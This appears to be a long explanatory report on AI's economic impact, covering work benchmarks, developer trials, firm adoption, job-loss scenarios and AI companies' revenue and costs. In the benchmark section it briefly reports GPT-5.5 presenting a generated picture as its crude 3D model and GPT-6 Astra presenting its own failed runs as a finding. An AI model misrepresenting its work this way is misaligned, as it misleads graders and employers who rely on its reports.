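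Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored each output against the requirements an employee would have to meet. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard for employees.

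This test is closer to a real job than the others because the models have to work out for themselves what the organisation wants. But it covers only one small research institute, and it leaves out work AI already does well. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing such tasks, the score can stay low while the share of work that is automated rises.

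### Why the scores differ so much

*APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 480 assignments written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham compared it with the Remote Labor Index and GDPval when all three had scores from the same period.

| Test | Average human time | Information supplied | Who grades, and how | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
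| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | People, against a professional's work | 4% |
| *APEX-Agents* | 2 hours | Many irrelevant files as well | AI, against a list of required facts | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | People, against a professional's work | 74% |

Task length alone does not explain the differences between the tests' scores. Longer tasks do offer more chances to go wrong, and an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36 percent of the time. But the test with the shortest tasks has the middle score, and within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. Agents finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing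 music.

The type of work probably matters more. The Remote Labor Index leans towards video, design and 3D models, which current systems handle less well than text. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media make up only about 3 percent of the American white-collar wage bill in the first section's table. A score on such projects may therefore understate the wage-weighted automated share.

Missing context has the opposite effect. In all three tests the instructions are complete, and the agent delivers its work once, without asking questions or holding a follow-up meeting. Many jobs consist largely of finding out what a client or manager wants. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need contact with a client, such as tutoring and customer service. *APEX-Agents* does require the agent to search through duplicate files and unrelated projects, but its tasks were also revised to make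 them harder for AI, so its score may be too low for ordinary work of the same kind.

Scores also depend on what counts as success. If every report has ten requirements and a model always meets nine, it scores 90 percent with partial credit and zero if graders require a complete pass. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of more than 1,000 professional tasks developed with over 250 experts, found an average full pass rate below 1 percent on its hardest tier. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on this test by 5.5 points. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), that lead is on a partial-credit measure, and the comparison uses 122 tasks for Astra and 113 for Fable.

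AI graders can distort the result too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human grades of older models. But it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent, almost three times the rate human graders gave. One project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, supposedly showing its 3D model. The actual 3D model was crude and had no textures, but a judge would have to open the file to notice.

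### What checking costs

These scores don't include the time employers spend checking whether the work is good. In a hypothetical office, analysts write 100 reports a year at ten hours each, and an AI system can produce acceptable versions of 70 of them. Nobody knows in advance which 70, so analysts spend two hours checking each of the 100 AI reports, or 200 hours in total. They spend another 300 hours writing the other 30 reports from scratch. The work still takes 500 of the original 1,000 hours, so the office saves 50 percent of its time, rather than the 70 percent it would save if no checking were needed.

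If the AI's success rate is p and checking its work takes a fraction c of the time needed to do the work, the share of hours saved is p − c. This leaves out the price of the AI and the time spent writing instructions.

| Checking time, as a share of the task | 16% of outputs succeed | 70% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% saved | 60% saved | 80% saved |
| 20% | 4% lost | 50% saved | 70% saved |
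| 40% | 24% lost | 30% saved | 50% saved |

If the analysts can repair a bad report in half the time a new one takes, the saving rises to 65 percent. If they instead redo the bad reports from scratch but miss three of the 30, and each missed one later takes 50 hours to put right, the saving falls to 38 percent. Such mistakes can be hard to see. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

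When an AI's success rate is low, the computing alone can cost more than hiring a person. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project in the Remote Labor Index, a buyer would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, whereas the average project cost $633 when a person did it. The buyer would do much better to send the AI only the kinds of project it usually gets right. The automated share counts only work that AI does more cheaply than people, so a test score can overstate that share even on the test's own tasks.

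Savings may also come in jumps. In the invented office, raising the success rate from 70 to 90 percent adds 20 points to the saving, and trusting the system enough to stop checking its work adds another 20. Few systems are reliable enough for that. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and financial reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. An office that used it for such questions would still have to check the answers.

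Tests of this kind can show what a system does with a given budget, a set of tools and a complete brief, but not how many firms will buy it, what developers can charge, or whether a whole firm will produce more once some of its tasks take less time. A high score therefore supports only the first premise of the reinvestment argument.

### Randomized trials with software developers

A randomized trial measures how long people take to finish a task with and without AI, including the time they spend writing instructions, checking the output and fixing errors. METR (2026) describes two trials with software developers. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent longer. They had expected AI to make them faster, which is a reason to be careful with self-reported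 gains such as the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025, used by people who already knew their code very well. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger pool of developers. Returning developers needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits needed an estimated 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a slowdown.

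METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to join a study that required them to do some work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most, the trial measures only those on which it helps less. A blogger's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimates a 6 percent speedup overall but 12 percent on tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI.

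The real speedup in early 2026 was therefore probably larger than the measured one, but the trial doesn't show how much larger. METR, as quoted by the blog Birchtree, says that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025 and that the data are "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase." The trial also predates Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Such trials may get harder to run as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to give it up for half their tasks.

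Even a reliable trial would measure only individual tasks. If programming takes up half of a developer's week and AI cuts programming time by 18 percent, the developer saves 9 percent of the week. The firm may not produce more software as a result if something else, such as customers' decisions or security reviews, limits its output.

### Agents that try to do AI research

Programming is only one part of AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They used two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 for its use of the model and additional money for chips. The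 researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

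The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. When these failed, it concluded that no method of that type would work, which one author called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

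Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and got similar results. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work and had their own preferred answers to the questions, but the verdicts were clear enough that bias is unlikely to have reversed them. A more serious limitation is that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of it may come from improving a number that a computer can check, and agents have done far better at that.

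The weak link in these experiments, in Jones's sense, was deciding what to test and when to give up. It may not remain one for long, because when the agents reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the flaws that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. A developer could use such reviews to train better AI researchers if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether they can, because neither agent wrote a good paper.

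## Workplace data and surveys: what has changed where AI is used

### How many firms use AI

Most American firms still don't use AI. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked a large sample of businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services, and about one in ten said yes. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, including office work such as marketing and bookkeeping. On this broader question, Korinek and colleagues report, 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported 22 percent about eight months later. The jump from one in ten to 18 percent came largely from the new wording, but the later rise to 22 percent is a real increase in adoption.

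Large firms use AI more than small ones. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used it, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, no higher than the year before. Managers may be spending the early savings on getting the systems to work, or competition may be forcing them to pass the savings on to customers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the reported effects could be very small.

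Firms that use AI usually do so for a few tasks, and only some of the time, so Korinek and colleagues estimate how much of the economy's work involves AI. From records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, they calculate that AI plays a significant role in tasks that make up 14 percent of work. They assume it is used in one in ten instances of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 percent of all work, or about 2.2 percent of the work in cognitive occupations. Applying the 2.2 percent share to the first section's white-collar wage bill of about $4.9 trillion would give roughly $110 billion a year. The automated share is lower, because people do part of this work themselves with AI's help. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the reinvestment loop is starting from a small base.

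### Software, from code to customers

AI has gone furthest in software development, which also leaves unusually good records. Developers save related code changes together as a "commit". One or more commits go into a "pull request", which colleagues review before the changes join the main program. Finished versions go out to users as "releases".

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

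AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods gave average effects of only about 14 and 18 percent over the whole period, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

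The records suggest that developers met the target without splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the number of pull requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra work piled up at review. The company's total pull requests tripled, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI, which reviewed about 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 percent. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses bugs that surface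 months later and code that becomes harder to maintain.

The company's spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same nine months. At American pay, $856 is less than a tenth of a developer's monthly wage, so the purchase could easily be worthwhile. But an AI company's revenue from a customer can grow twentyfold while the customer's measured output less than doubles.

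He and colleagues had no data on whether the company's customers got more or better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each began using AI. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today probably use it privately. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

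| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three tools (before = 1) | Can the tools produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | Yes |
| Files changed | 3.9 | Yes |
| Commits | 2.8 | Yes |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | Yes |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | No |
| Releases | 1.3 | No |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to a bottleneck. Each stage of development combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as checking, coordinating and deciding what to build. If that effort stays the same, most of the extra code never reaches a user. The table fits this account well, because the gain falls from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold at the point where the tools stop doing the work.

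From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort at the next, even lower than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues assume for the whole economy. If 1 percent more code raises the next stage's output by 0.5 percent, then at this elasticity even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by only 26 percent. Demirer and colleagues obtained the estimate by assuming that a bottleneck explains the pattern, so it isn't separate evidence for one.

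### Other explanations for the missing releases

Part of the gap may come from the units. AI tends to write long code, so 17 times as many lines doesn't mean 17 times as much work. Releases also vary in size, and a team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one. The gain in finished software could then be larger than 30 percent.

The additional code may also be worse. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of code projects that adopted AI agents, found that warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18 percent and code complexity by about 35 percent. If developers discard much of what AI writes or spend time repairing it later, releases will lag behind commits even when reviewers have enough time.

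Customer demand may also limit the gains from AI. Demirer and colleagues measured the use of new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge by ratings or downloads. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, particularly on Apple's store and the Chrome store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry.

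These explanations have different consequences for the reinvestment loop. Better AI would fix poor code, and AI that people trusted to review code would remove the review bottleneck. Neither would do much to change the hours people spend using apps. Where customers already have as much software as they want, AI developers can earn money by making it cheaper to produce, but they can't count on demand growing with supply.

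Automating review has not clearly solved the problem of having too much code to review so far. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used a survey to test whether developers who review with AI find the volume easier to handle. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. Interviews suggested that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI in the first place, so the comparison may understate how useful AI review is.

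### Jobs for young office workers

Total employment figures show little effect from AI so far. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Anthropic's economists that tracks unemployment in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. General unemployment doubled in the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and the study's method would have detected a similar doubling in those occupations, from 3 to 6 percent. No such rise had occurred by March 2026, but the method could have missed a much smaller one.

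The best-known sign of an effect comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They compared workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI, controlling for firm-wide changes. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the comparison group. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall. In the economists' August 2026 update, the gap for young workers was 19 percent, but they still found no widespread displacement.

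The two results are compatible. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who never gets a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. A firm that stops hiring juniors but lays nobody off can therefore reduce young people's employment without raising measured unemployment in the occupation.

It is harder to establish whether AI caused the fall, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Allowing for firm-wide changes solves part of this problem, but not if firms under pressure cut junior programmers before junior salespeople.

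Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline in entry-level jobs. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a great deal from sitting near experienced colleagues. When those colleagues work from home, training a beginner takes more effort, and a firm may prefer to hire someone who already knows the work. On this account, entry-level jobs would have declined even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the decline also appears in occupations that are hard to do remotely, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. It could still explain part of the decline, but payroll records alone can't show how much.

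Even if AI caused all of the change among workers aged 22 to 25, the effect on the automated share would be small, because these workers are a small part of the white-collar workforce and earn less than average. They are worth watching mainly because firms usually find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so a larger change would probably show up among beginners first.

### What it costs to fit AI into a firm

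An insurer that wants AI to settle claims would face several adaptation costs. Engineers have to connect the AI to a claims database that may be decades old. Managers have to decide which medical and financial records it may read, and lawyers have to decide who is responsible if it wrongly refuses a claim. The insurer also has to reorganise the claims department, because it will need fewer people to process routine files and more to examine unusual ones.

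Data from the software company provide some evidence on integration. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 percent in code projects created since 2022. In older projects, the estimated gain was 12 percent and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. But most large firms run on old systems, and this result suggests they will gain less at first.

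In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The sum was small, but a bank or hospital that is liable in the same way has good reason to keep people checking AI's work.

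One software company took most of a year to learn to use AI and reorganise its work around it. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI, then by roughly half after three to six months, and doubled only after about nine months. This case is described as close to ideal, so other firms will probably need longer.

Much of the adaptation cost is the same whatever the size of the firm. If it costs $2 million to fit an AI system to a claims office and each replaced clerk saves $40,000 a year, as in the first section, an insurer with 100 such clerks recovers the money in six months, while one with five needs ten years. This would help explain why adoption is higher among large firms.

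Earlier technologies had much longer delays. The economic historian Paul David studied the electrification of American factories, which could buy power from central stations starting in the 1880s. Many owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that heavy investment in computers had barely shown up in productivity statistics. According to research that He and colleagues cite, the computers of the 1970s to 1990s brought benefits only when firms also changed their workflows, trained staff and let more people make decisions.

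A delay like this postpones the revenue that the reinvestment loop depends on, but developers still have to pay for the next model on schedule. Investors might cover a gap of a year or two, but not one of 40 years.

The delay will probably be shorter this time, mainly because AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into a workplace. A firm can have an AI agent write the software that connects it to an old database, or document how the database works, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. Firms also already have the computers and networks that AI needs. The software company put AI review on most of its pull requests within months and reached its target in ten.

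This reply is strongest for integration, which is mostly programming. It is weaker for liability, because courts and regulators decide who is responsible, and for reorganisation, because managers have to persuade people to give up parts of their jobs. Even in programming, AI helped least with the company's oldest code, where adaptation would cost most. The most likely outcome is a delay of years in most industries, which is much shorter than the delay with electricity but long compared with the few months between new AI models.

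### What economists and the public expect

The forecast of 3.5 percent annual growth mentioned earlier comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, covered 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. At 3.5 percent, the American economy would double in 20 years, rather than 29 at the 2025 rate of 2.4 percent. That would be a large gain over a lifetime, but far below explosive growth as Erdil and Besiroglu define it.

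The answers also predate the mid-2026 models that raised test scores so much, but the 3.5 percent forecast already assumes extremely rapid progress. The new models could make such progress more likely without changing what respondents think would follow from it.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save, then used their model to work out the economic results. The median respondent's answers imply growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2030. The public appears to expect more growth than economists do, but few respondents had a growth rate in mind when they answered, and the result depends heavily on the model. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

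### Anthropic's scenarios for office jobs

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios show how much adoption and wages affect job losses. Their category of cognitive occupations includes sales, teaching and nursing as well as office work. It covers 62 percent of American workers and is much broader than the eight groups in the first section. The table converts their percentages into numbers of jobs using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of 155.5 million employees.

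| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Cognitive work AI does alone | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Change in cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Approximate number of jobs lost | 0.5 million | 3.8 million | 21 million |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |

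Jobs fall by much less than the share of work AI does alone, because people whose tasks disappear can move to the office work that remains. AI also creates some new tasks for people in the modest and substantial scenarios, but none in the extreme one.

Adoption matters as much as capability. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 80 percent of cognitive work and people use it in 60 percent of those instances. If AI were equally capable but adoption were only 20 percent, as in the modest scenario, AI would be involved in 16 percent of cognitive work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario. High adaptation costs could prevent most of the job losses for some years, even with very capable systems.

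The size of the job losses also depends on how quickly pay adjusts, which no one can predict well for a shock of this kind. Korinek and colleagues assume that, within a year, wages in cognitive occupations close half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed. If wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, only 1.3 percent of cognitive jobs would disappear, but pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, 28.5 percent would disappear, and workers who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI. The number of lost jobs can therefore badly understate or overstate office workers' losses.

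In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more alarming forecast, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). Unemployment reaches that range only in the extreme scenario, at 11.9 percent across all workers. By May 2026, Amodei had moderated his view and described automation as a way to multiply what workers produce. He invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of something in total when each job requires less of it.

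Economists who reviewed the scenarios also disagreed about this. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to general readers, lists unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates effects already visible. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people think it is powerful, but it published the equations, so anyone can try other assumptions.

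The three paths barely differ before 2028. All of them have low unemployment among office workers in 2026, so we can't use today's low rate to tell which path the economy is on.

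## AI companies' accounts: revenue, spending and capability since 2023

Until October 2026, people outside the AI companies had to judge the reinvestment loop from leaks and figures the companies chose to announce. On October 26, Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. It added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, so its figures still come mostly from investor documents that reporters have seen.

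### Revenue

According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. These are the most reliable revenue figures for either company because auditors must check the annual accounts in a prospectus. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 results are unaudited. The table combines Rijo's quarterly figures with those in Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026). The remaining quarters were calculated by subtracting the reported quarters from the half-year and annual totals.

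| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.38 | |
| April–June 2025 | 0.79 | 109% |
| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.05 | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 47% |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) correctly describes that quarter as a slowdown. But revenue grew just as slowly at the end of 2025, right before two quarters in which it more than doubled. The third quarter's growth of 47 percent, if sustained for a year, would still be a 4.7-fold rise, within the four- to fivefold range that 80,000 Hours gives for the leading AI companies. Growth continued at about the same pace in October. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), Anthropic's run-rate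 revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from $71 billion to $81 billion that month.

OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its finance chief put annualised revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, Sherwood News reported. It was near $50 billion at the end of September 2026, according to leaked documents cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter, Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That was nearly triple the figure a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

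In late September several outlets had reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion instead of $50 billion. The difference seems to come from sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, which Anthropic counts as revenue and OpenAI leaves out. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites an unnamed person who said that the higher figure, $68 billion in one version, included partners' gross revenue so that investors could compare the two companies. If so, the companies were almost level in September, and Anthropic's apparent lead in annualised revenue comes mostly from the difference in accounting.

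### Revenue beside the wage bill

Together the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year. That equals 2.2 percent of the $4.93 trillion that workers in the eight American white-collar groups earn. The comparison is rough because some of the revenue comes from abroad, and many of the roughly 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026) presumably use it outside work. The total also leaves out Google, Microsoft and all other sellers.

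Korinek and colleagues estimated that American office work involving AI accounts for roughly $110 billion in wages a year. If all the companies' revenue came from American offices, employers would be paying about as much for AI as for the workers who use it, and few would keep doing that. Either much of the revenue comes from elsewhere or firms use AI more than the estimate assumes, and both are probably true.

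Revenue is a poor guide to the share of work that is automated, because it also depends on price. If AI costs a third of the wage, as in the example of the clerk, $108 billion pays for $324 billion worth of work, or 6.6 percent of the wage bill. If it costs a tenth, the same money pays for 22 percent. The controlled tests make the higher figure very hard to believe. Much of what customers buy also helps people with work they still do themselves.

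Most of Anthropic's growth seems to come from customers it already had. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue rose 13-fold over the same year. Like the software company's rising bill for Claude Code, this suggests that firms that have adapted to AI keep finding more for it to do, though not that they produce nine times as much with it.

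Anthropic's revenue is still far below the total American white-collar wage bill, but if it grew 4.7-fold a year from October's $81 billion, it would exceed that bill in under three years. Parekh reports that the company warns investors to expect slower growth, possibly much slower.

### Where the money goes

An AI developer pays for computing power to develop a model and again each time a customer uses it. Anthropic uses the same chips for both, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* separates the two as far as possible using the filing.

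| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Computing power, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| of which serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| of which free access (estimate, at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| of which training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, down from 88 cents a year earlier. After that cost, marketing and payments to sales partners, 66 cents were left. The reinvestment argument requires AI's work to leave a surplus for development, and at Anthropic it now does. In early 2025 the company spent more than its entire revenue on training and research computing. A year later that spending had grown fivefold but took about 36 cents of each dollar of revenue.

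Outsiders can't check the 85 percent margin, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides which computing counts as serving. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, which raised the margin by keeping its chips busy and its prices up. And a developer can't keep all of the margin as profit, because customers would move to better models within months if it stopped training new ones. Part of the $5.93 billion therefore goes toward maintaining current revenue rather than increasing it.

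Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing climbed from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 by mid-2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter. Computing costs that quarter were about $10 billion, up from $5.6 billion in the second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Half of the third-quarter bill was for capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. If the shortage was temporary, the ratio should recover as cheaper capacity arrives, but if demand keeps exceeding the capacity Anthropic has booked, the company will keep paying the higher price.

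### Losses, and who covers them

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes become more valuable as the company does, and under accounting rules the company must record that increase as a loss, even though no money leaves it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half to changes in the notes' value.

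Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. It made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. The third-quarter loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations; without them, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes both those charges and pay in shares, fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third.

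OpenAI, by contrast, lost about $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion, so investors covered slightly more than half of its costs. In the second quarter it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of about $6.7 billion. Costs rose by roughly 24 percent between the two quarters, while revenue rose by about 50 percent. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even in about a year. One quarter's growth is weak evidence for such a forecast, and revenue may grow more slowly because OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win customers.

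Investors have supplied far more money than Anthropic has used. Parekh reports that it had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November, Anthropic itself sold about 956 million more shares at $83 each, for $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Six of its suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion worth, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

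Anthropic needs that money for computing power it has already promised to buy. Its purchase commitments and leases come to about $900 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months and some running to 2045. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven large contracts and calculates that Anthropic must pay 70 percent of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Until recently, Anthropic rented almost all its computing power. Tully notes that the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other fixed assets in the first half of the year, while its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash. It is now starting to pay for the chips in some data centres itself.

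Whether these commitments are prudent depends almost entirely on revenue growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full. If Anthropic spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, as it did in the third quarter, it needs revenue of about $180 billion a year to pay for those deals, or 2.2 times October's run rate.

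| Anthropic's revenue grows by | Time until revenue reaches $180 billion a year |
|---|---|
| 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter | 6 months |
| 100% a year | 14 months |
| 20% a year | 4 years and 4 months |

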